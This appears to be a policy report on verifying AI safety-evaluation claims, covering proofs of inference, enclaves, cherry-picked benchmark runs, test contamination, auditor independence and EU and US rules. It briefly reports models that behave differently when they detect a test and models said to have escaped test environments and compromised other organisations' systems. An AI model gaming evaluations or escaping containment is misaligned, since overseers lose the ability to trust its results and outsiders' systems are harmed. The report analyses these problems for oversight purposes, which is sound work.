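Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes proving parts of the ordinary floating-point computation instead. The provider commits in advance to the weights, the hidden instructions, the sampling rule and the permitted rounding error. The model then runs as usual while software records its intermediate values. Afterwards, the provider commits to this record and proves that randomly selected parts of it are correct to within the permitted error. If a fraction σ of the computation is bad, k random checks catch it with probability

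- 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at one half, 105 checks all miss the problem with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of getting past them.

Cheating below the threshold can go undetected. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering the threshold to one tenth raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song designed the scheme to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and states that it may miss small changes to the output. A developer who wanted a better safety score might need to change only a few words in each of 12 answers.

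The scheme is also at an early stage. Its published proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, in a mode that requires an outside source of randomness.

Other methods are faster but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals only those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Each proof also reveals the weights along the path, which a developer of a secret model might not accept. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adapts techniques for computing on private data and reports being about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on the same model. It acknowledges that its guarantees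 differ from those of a zero-knowledge proof.

### What the proof leaves open

A proof that Lab L's committed weights gave 500 answers does not show that customers' answers come from the same weights. To check this, each customer would need a proof for their own answers that matched the same commitment. South and colleagues suggest that users could challenge the provider to prove selected answers after the fact. They acknowledge that a late proof shows only that the provider has a model that could have produced the answer, not that this model served it at the time.

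The proof also does not show where the requests came from. If the test set is public, a verifier can compare the requests in the proofs with the published ones. HazardSet is private, so a proof might contain only its hash. Lab L could write 500 harmless requests, hash them and truthfully prove a result of "0 of 500". South and colleagues note that results on a private test set mean nothing in isolation. They suggest that a company or regulator could maintain such a set as a standard measure. A verifier could then check that the hash in Lab L's proof matched the one the owner had published.

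Scoring needs separate evidence. A multiple-choice test is simple because a program only compares each answer with a key. Lab L's scorer is a second language model. If Lab L kept the answers secret, it would also have to prove that this model had labelled them as stated, which might take another 500 proofs. If people judged the answers, a verifier would have to rely on their signed statements, because no circuit could represent their judgement.

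### Proofs compared with enclaves

| | Enclave | Proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What a verifier must trust | The chip manufacturer, and everyone with physical access to the machine | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Extra computing | Less than 5%, according to NVIDIA | 41 to 94 times the normal computation |
| Can the evaluator see the weights? | No | No with FlashProve, but Sable's proofs gradually reveal them |
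| Can the developer see the questions? | No | Yes, if the developer runs the model |
| Version tested | Can be the commercial version | An integer version, in FlashProve and Sable |

Song adds that enclaves depend on particular chips and that attestation does not extend to some widely used AI processors, such as Google's TPUs. Proofs are not tied to particular chips, but they still depend on software. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve exists in three forms (the paper, a machine-checked version of the protocol and the code that runs) and that Anthropic does not promise that all three match. To reduce this risk, Anthropic's team wrote a second, slower verifier in the proof-checking language Lean, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. A mistake in the program that generates proofs is less worrying for the reader of a claim, because a correct verifier would reject a false proof however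 it was made. Such a mistake could still expose the developer's weights.

A proof is most useful when Lab L tests its own model in its own data centre, because that is where a hardware report is least convincing. It would have served AVERI less well in the Gemini pilot, because Google would have had to see the prompts that AVERI wanted to keep out of Google's training data. For monitoring between parties who do not trust each other, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favours examining evidence on computers cut off from any network, and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B", to be used if they mature.

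## How an authentic claim can still mislead

Suppose that every check on Lab L's claim succeeds, and that no intruder has hijacked its signing account or extracted a hardware key. A customer might then reason as follows:

1. Lab L signed "12 of 500", and nobody has altered the claim since.
2. The claim identifies Model M by the hash of its weights.
3. Lab L ran HazardSet 1.2 on those weights as stated.
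4. Therefore, Model M is safe to use.

The first three statements can be true while the fourth is false. To infer the fourth from the first three, the customer has to assume that the published result is typical of Lab L's results, that Model M had not been trained on the questions, that customers receive the model Lab L tested, and that HazardSet measures what the customer means by "safe". Each of these assumptions has failed for at least one well-known AI test.

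### Publishing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The company that runs it, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

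Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased model variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only one score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it launched its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard.

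This practice inflates scores because every score is partly luck. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants on 500 questions, that each variant has a true score of 50%, and that their errors are independent. The standard error of each score is

- √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

On average, the highest of 27 such scores is about two standard errors above the true value, so the company can expect its best variant to look about 4.5 points better than it is. Luck can make a safety result look better in the same way. If 27 variants of Model M each had a true compliance rate of 2.4% on HazardSet, the lowest result would average about 6 of 500. Lab L could sign that result with a complete and accurate record of the run, even though the measured rate would be half the true rate.

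Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one of their models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four models in between. Two different release candidates for a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. Elsewhere in their paper, Singh and colleagues give the gain as about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes come in. LMArena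 also said that any company could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

LMArena has the better argument about size, since its critics' figures depend on an assumption and conflict with each other. But the overlapping margins do not answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from noise like the 17-point gap between identical models. New votes gradually correct the error on Chatbot Arena, but HazardSet has a fixed list of questions and no new votes, so a lucky result would stand until someone repeated the test.

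LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable when the variants really differ, but a reader who sees one score cannot tell how much of it comes from a better model and how much from luck. Arena still lets companies test multiple variants privately and gives the results only to the company, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026. It now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

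It is unclear how common selective reporting is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading companies report with their abilities on other benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report them strategically. But the analysis counted a benchmark as reported if any leading company had reported it even once, so it could easily miss one company's selective use of one test.

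Developers can also choose which configuration to report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns against publishing results only for models with safeguards applied. Such a model may look much less dangerous than it would if someone bypassed the safeguards. Lab L's fuller claim avoids this problem by stating that the content filter was off.

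### Registering tests and logging every run

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. If Lab L had to publish all 27 HazardSet results, readers would see that the average was about 12 and would give little weight to the score of 6.

Chatbot Arena can enforce such a rule because voting happens on its own site, so it knows about every variant. But Lab L can run HazardSet on its own machines, and a transparency log cannot reveal a run that nobody entered. Even with a full log, readers would have to decide which runs to count, since developers routinely test unfinished models and fix faulty test programs.

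A second remedy is to register evaluations in advance. Reuel and colleagues recommend that evaluators publicly register or commit to a protocol before a run, including the methods and decision criteria, and document any later deviations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers should disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompt versions they tried and which models they used. It argues that experiments with AI agents are so cheap to repeat that researchers can try many versions without readers knowing.

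Its template also requires researchers to decide beforehand how to treat refused, filtered or malformed answers. Suppose the scorer on HazardSet labelled 12 answers "complied" and could not classify eight others. Lab L could drop the eight and report 12 of 492, or 2.4%, or count them as compliance and report 20 of 500, or 4.0%. Either choice is defensible, but Lab L should make it before seeing which gives the better number.

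A transparency log would let Lab L prove that it registered its plan before it signed the result, but not that it registered the plan before it ran the test. Lab L might run HazardSet 27 times, keep the best result, register a plan for a single run and then sign the saved result with a later date. The rule about disclosing pilot tests prohibits this, but outsiders would have to trust Lab L to obey it.

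Developers can also change their minds about what a result means after seeing it. Lab L might have considered 1% the highest acceptable rate, then raised that limit after measuring 2.4%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers publicly register an "indicative" set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. This would make an unannounced change of threshold easier to spot. But because the set is only indicative, a developer could still argue that an alarming result was an exception.

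### Questions the model has already seen

A model can also do well because its training data contained the test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set from the MATH benchmark, which has 5,000 competition mathematics problems with solutions.

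With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, they scored near the maximum, but they had memorised the solutions rather than learned the mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, performance fell back to that of uncontaminated models, which solved almost none. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes models pick words more randomly, also exposed the memorisation. It cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for those with ten copies or fewer.

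The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, so the thresholds of ten and 100 copies may not apply to commercial models. But larger models do memorise tests. SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of 500 programming tasks taken from public projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all recall the original solution or specific details of the wording for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and asked other developers to do the same.

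If the 500 requests in HazardSet, a safety test, contaminated Model M's training data, the model could learn to refuse them while still answering similar ones. Every signature, hardware report and mathematical proof would remain valid, because the model did refuse those requests.

One way to check for memorisation is to reword the requests. If Model M complied with 2.4% of the originals but 15% of reworded versions, memorisation would be a likely explanation. This check is less effective at detecting training on material that resembles the test without copying it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) compares the effects of such training to those of memorisation. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that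 the experiment does not show a similar gain on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately, but private questions are harder to train on only if the developer cannot get them. *The Benchmark Trap* gives the example of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, kept its involvement secret until o3's release and agreed only verbally not to train on the questions. Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept the agreement, though this does not show that OpenAI broke it. Running the test in an enclave can hide the questions from the developer only if the developer does not already have them.

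Secrecy also makes a test harder to criticise. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that proprietary tests limit access and depend on their owners' continued goodwill. Outsiders found faulty questions in public benchmarks by reading them, which they could not do with HazardSet.

### A released model that differs from the tested one

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement said that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta had customised that version to appeal to LMArena's voters, and it was different from the Maverick that anyone could download.

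After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised.

Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", and according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But readers could not learn from the entry that the score did not apply to the model they could download. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was on poor terms with the company by then, but the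 contests LMArena published support the part of his account about customisation.

Provenance tools are well suited to this problem. If Meta had signed a result record containing the hash of the tested weights, anyone who had downloaded Maverick could have seen that the hashes differed. Arena's current policy instead requires a company that wants a public score before a model's general release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena removes the score if it finds a difference. But neither Arena nor customers can compare the weights of a hosted model, so a difference could go unnoticed.

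### A narrow test presented as broad assurance

Even a fresh test, run once on the released model, may not measure the kind of safety a customer cares about. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order. Tests of knowledge and reasoning generally did, but many pairs of tests for refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection produced rankings that were almost unrelated or negatively correlated. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model beat its rivals on one refusal test even if it trailed them on another.

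Desai and colleagues caution that this does not make the tests bad, because safety may consist of several separate properties. In that case, one good result covers only one of them.

Some tests seem to measure something other than what their names suggest. BBQ is meant to measure social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models.

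The scoring can be wrong too. OpenAI had experts examine 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the faulty tasks marked working programs as wrong. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Such faults make a coding assistant look worse than it is, and on a test of dangerous abilities they would make a model look safer than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar fault in a widely used evaluation harness, which gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70% until they helped to fix it. An enclave or a mathematical proof could have certified that the harness ran exactly as written even while it contained this fault.

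Many benchmark designers do little to rule out such problems. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 experts. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which cites the review, 47.8% of the benchmarks measured something whose definition is contested, and only 16% reported any statistical testing.

Desai and colleagues recommend that designers state exactly what they intend to measure and compare each new test with existing ones. They have published their data to make this comparison easy. Designers may find that a bias test behaves like a reasoning test. But few existing benchmarks have been validated, so the comparison can't show that a whole group of similar tests measures anything useful.

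The number of questions also limits what a result can show, especially about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no harmful answers should change a reader's mind. The reader compares a worrying harm rate, p₁, with an acceptable one, p₀. After n requests without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the worrying rate are multiplied by

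- ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))ⁿ

Suppose Lab L signs "0 of 500", and a customer initially thinks harm rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. The result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.08, so its probability falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.78, and the probability of the higher rate falls only to about 44%. The customer has learned very little about the rarer harm, although a service with millions of users would produce it often.

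Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Even 100,000 independent requests without a harmful answer could not halve the odds if the worrying rate was below about 0.0014%.

As a remedy, Kaur suggests tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 ordinary requests at a harm rate of 0.1%. Those percentages are illustrative, and evaluators would need models already known to be safe or unsafe to measure them. The calculation assumes that the model treats test requests like any others, but some models behave differently when they detect a test.

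## What an outside evaluator's signature is worth

Lab L could answer some of these doubts by having an outsider test Model M. Suppose a private testing firm, Evaluator E, runs HazardSet and signs a statement that Model M complied with 12 of 500 requests. Customers will probably trust this statement more than Lab L's own claim, but whether that extra trust is justified depends on E's independence, competence and access.

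Independence means E has no stake in the result and controls what it publishes. Competence means E's staff know how to test for this kind of danger and interpret the results. Access means E can examine enough of the system, for long enough, to support its conclusion.

An outside evaluator's signature doesn't prove that the evaluator is independent and competent, or that it had enough time and access to test the model properly. The signature would still verify if the lab owned the evaluator, if the evaluator's staff had never tested a model before, or if they had spent only one afternoon with the public chatbot. An accreditation body could sign a statement that the evaluator is qualified, but customers would then have to trust that body's judgement.

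An evaluator can have one of these properties without the others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Tech Policy Press) reports that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Tech Policy Press), a founder of the federal AI safety effort recalls a "small, excellent team" without the funding or access to work inside the leading companies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that the science of evaluation is itself in question. That also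 makes an evaluator's competence hard to judge.

E's signature, like Lab L's on its own claim, identifies someone to hold responsible if a later test contradicts the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite evidence that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They also cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor in that position may fear losing a client more than damaging its reputation.

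Legal liability could make an auditor's signature worth more. But auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they audit, and the threat of a lawsuit might lead them to refuse to audit the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices. Such protection would reduce the liability attached to each signature, so they want it narrow enough that either the developer or the auditor remains liable for any harm.

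### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit relies on the company's word. The audits are for developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They cover the whole company, because a company can have a safe public product and a riskier internal one.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main evidence | Can detect | Cannot rule out |
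|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of several model versions, with and without filters; company statements; some interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities and failed safeguards | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper system access, samples of test logs, decision records, reruns of some company tests | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed systems |
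| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring, cryptographic records of computing use | Most concealment | Compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

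The cost figures are rough guesses. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 not yet feasible, though possible by late 2027 with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

An AAL-2 audit could help detect selective reporting, a problem that signatures and logs cannot solve. If Lab L ran HazardSet 27 times and published only the best result, auditors reading its internal test logs might find the other 26 runs. They could still miss those runs, because auditors at this level see only samples and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

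Hardware attestation first appears at AAL-4, where auditors no longer make that assumption. They would also interview staff, inspect buildings at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. A company can use hardware attestation for a single test long before AAL-4, as Google did in its double-blind pilot, but that would not raise the rest of an audit to that level.

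### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set five conditions:

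1. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and do not make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The company may request only time-limited redactions, for reasons such as privacy, security or trade secrets.
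4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories cite the Forum's own standard, AEF-1, as an example of more detailed terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor, so it misses recent jobs and pending offers. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. When the non-profit evaluator METR assessed Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job there, yet METR could correctly answer "No". METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman relies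 on that disclosure, but AEF-1's employment question did not require it.

AEF-1 also does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment on that basis. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

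Bak-Coleman's argument about recent employment is strong because people in other fields have been asked about it for years. Banning everyone with a past tie would be harder, since many frontier AI experts have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company.

Financial independence is difficult for a similar reason. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least

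- 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 clients to stay within the 10% limit
- 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7, so 7 clients, to stay within the 15% limit

Few companies develop frontier AI, so a specialist auditor might never find enough clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the field may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

### Access and evidence

Some claims are impossible to check without access. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

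But access alone does not make an evaluation useful, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. If E's staff spent six months at Lab L with a login for every system, a customer would learn nothing just from that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. E could then report, for example, that Lab L claimed to have run HazardSet once but that the lab's logs showed 27 runs.

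GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious concerns. With regular reports, readers could notice if an evaluator went silent or a company ignored a warning.

It is still unclear how much access companies will give outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

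### Accreditation and who assigns the auditor

Even a well-paid evaluator with full access may hesitate to publish a damaging result if Lab L decides whom to hire next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would take that decision away from the developer. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, help fund them through an opt-in industry fee, and assign them to audits.

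Academics and government institutes publish tests of AI systems, so the memo overstates the problem when it says that AI safety claims "rely entirely" on evaluations by companies themselves or by vendors they select. But its concern about selection is justified, because outsiders usually need a developer's permission for deeper access.

Neutral assignment would address it directly, but a company that expects a bad result can stay out of an opt-in scheme. The memo also warns of growing partisan influence over federal agencies. A government that could pressure the clearinghouse could influence which auditors got the most sensitive work.

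Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit modelled on the board that oversees US financial auditors. It would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. Several governments could appoint its board members so that no single government controlled it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, accredit evaluators.

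Accreditation could help customers judge an auditor's competence, but an accredited auditor can still run too narrow a test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

An outside evaluation can be independent, competent and well informed and still change nothing. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, examines 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The paper classifies 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers'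 own published frameworks.

Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For each, the researchers looked for a specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction. They found none for 154 (86%). They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

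The 86% figure does not mean that companies ignored all 154 findings, because a developer that quietly fixed a flaw after reading a report would count as not responding. Customers can't distinguish a silent fix from no fix, though, so the study is good evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a warning had any effect. Casper had supported stronger oversight before the study appeared, by co-writing *Frontier AI Auditing* and signing the Forum's letter. The study likewise calls for formal rules on access, response and follow-up, like those in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

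### Whether cryptography reduces trust or moves it

Supporters of cryptographic evidence want claims to depend less on auditors' honesty. If a proof or an enclave determines the score, an evaluator hoping for a job at Lab L cannot change it from 12 to 10. Anyone can check the proof, including a rival company or a foreign government that would never accept Lab L's choice of auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that public zero-knowledge certificates could avoid "the need for an independent auditor or trusted third party" for the properties they cover.

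Cost is another argument for cryptographic proofs. Proving 500 answers with Sable would cost about $32, while even the lightest audit might cost $300,000, though the audit would cover far more. Cryptography could also make human audits easier to arrange. If evaluators could test a model without being able to steal it, developers would have less reason to limit access to a few trusted insiders.

Sceptics reply that someone still has to choose the test, write the scoring rule and hold the keys. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, observe that the companies that build and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations, and that the results are used for marketing as well as governance. A proof would make a misleading "0 of 500" result from a badly chosen test look more authoritative.

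*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Cryptography can help only with the second question, what the company tested. Even then, trust in the keys can be misplaced, as the forged hardware reports in the TEE.fail research showed.

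The supporters are right that customers would no longer need to trust E for the parts of a claim that a computer can check, but the sceptics are right that people would still make the most consequential choices. How much that matters depends on who makes them. If Lab L picks the test, the scorer and the evaluator, a proof mainly protects customers from errors and tampering after those choices. If someone with no stake in the result makes the choices before the run, a proof can stop both Lab L and the evaluator from changing the outcome.

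## What laws and regulators require or could require

A government could make some of those choices for Lab L, for example by naming the test it must run or the auditor it must hire. So far, governments have mostly told developers to report results and let them choose the form of the report. None of the regimes in the table appears to require developers of general-purpose models to sign their results cryptographically or publish them in a machine-readable format.

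| Regime | Evidence about evaluations | Who sees it | How it identifies the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | All results relevant to large-scale risks, with methods and sample answers | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Name and versions, plus a hash or web address "where available" |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public, and a state agency for models used internally | No set identifier |
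| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | No set identifier |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual outside audit, and summaries of risk assessments | The public, under the act's publication rules | None reported |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside assessment of each company's safety controls | A committee of the company's board | None |

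### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. Providers must also reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and regulators will assume that signatories who follow it comply with the Act. The European Commission could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

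Of these texts, the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) has the strictest requirements for test results. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report containing every evaluation result relevant to the model's systemic risks. Lab L would have to report "12 of 500" with a description of the test, the scoring method and the steps it took to draw out the model's full abilities. It would also have to compare the risks with and without its safeguards. The AI Office receives the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. Signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

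Signatories also attach at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to show the AI Office what a test looks like, but they are a weak check on the score. If Model M had really complied with 60 of the 500 requests, the chance that five random answers would all be refusals is

- (440 ÷ 500) × (439 ÷ 499) × (438 ÷ 498) × (437 ÷ 497) × (436 ÷ 496) ≈ 53%

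The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but it would still depend on Lab L to draw that sample honestly. The code does not require Lab L to commit to the full set of answers in advance, for example by submitting a hash of them.

Signatories must update the report when they have good reason to think their safety case no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must usually do so at least every six months. If Lab L planned to replace Model M's weights in June and the change was material, it would have to reassess the risks first. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of changes. These rules help ensure that a claim still describes the system in use, but Lab L makes the initial decision about whether a change is material.

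Providers record a model's identity in a separate document, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Its "model authenticity" field is for evidence of the model's origin, such as a hash for a downloadable model or a web address for a hosted one. A web address is a poor identifier because the weights behind it can change. Providers give this evidence to authorities only on request, and the form does not require them to share it with companies that build products on the model. Those companies get the model's name and a list of its public versions, so they may have no hash to compare with a test report, even when one exists.

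The code also requires outside evaluation, with exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a developer can go without independent evaluators if its model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer must explain to the AI Office why it chose its evaluator or why it has none.

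The Act is stricter about the form of documentation for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules apply later than the ones for general-purpose models. Providers must keep test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and a machine-readable declaration of conformity, signed by hand or electronically. A handwritten signature on a test report would identify someone to hold responsible but would not tie the report to a particular file of weights.

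### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months. It can redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

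The act does not specify how detailed these summaries must be, so Lab L might comply without publishing the 12, the 500 or the name of the test.

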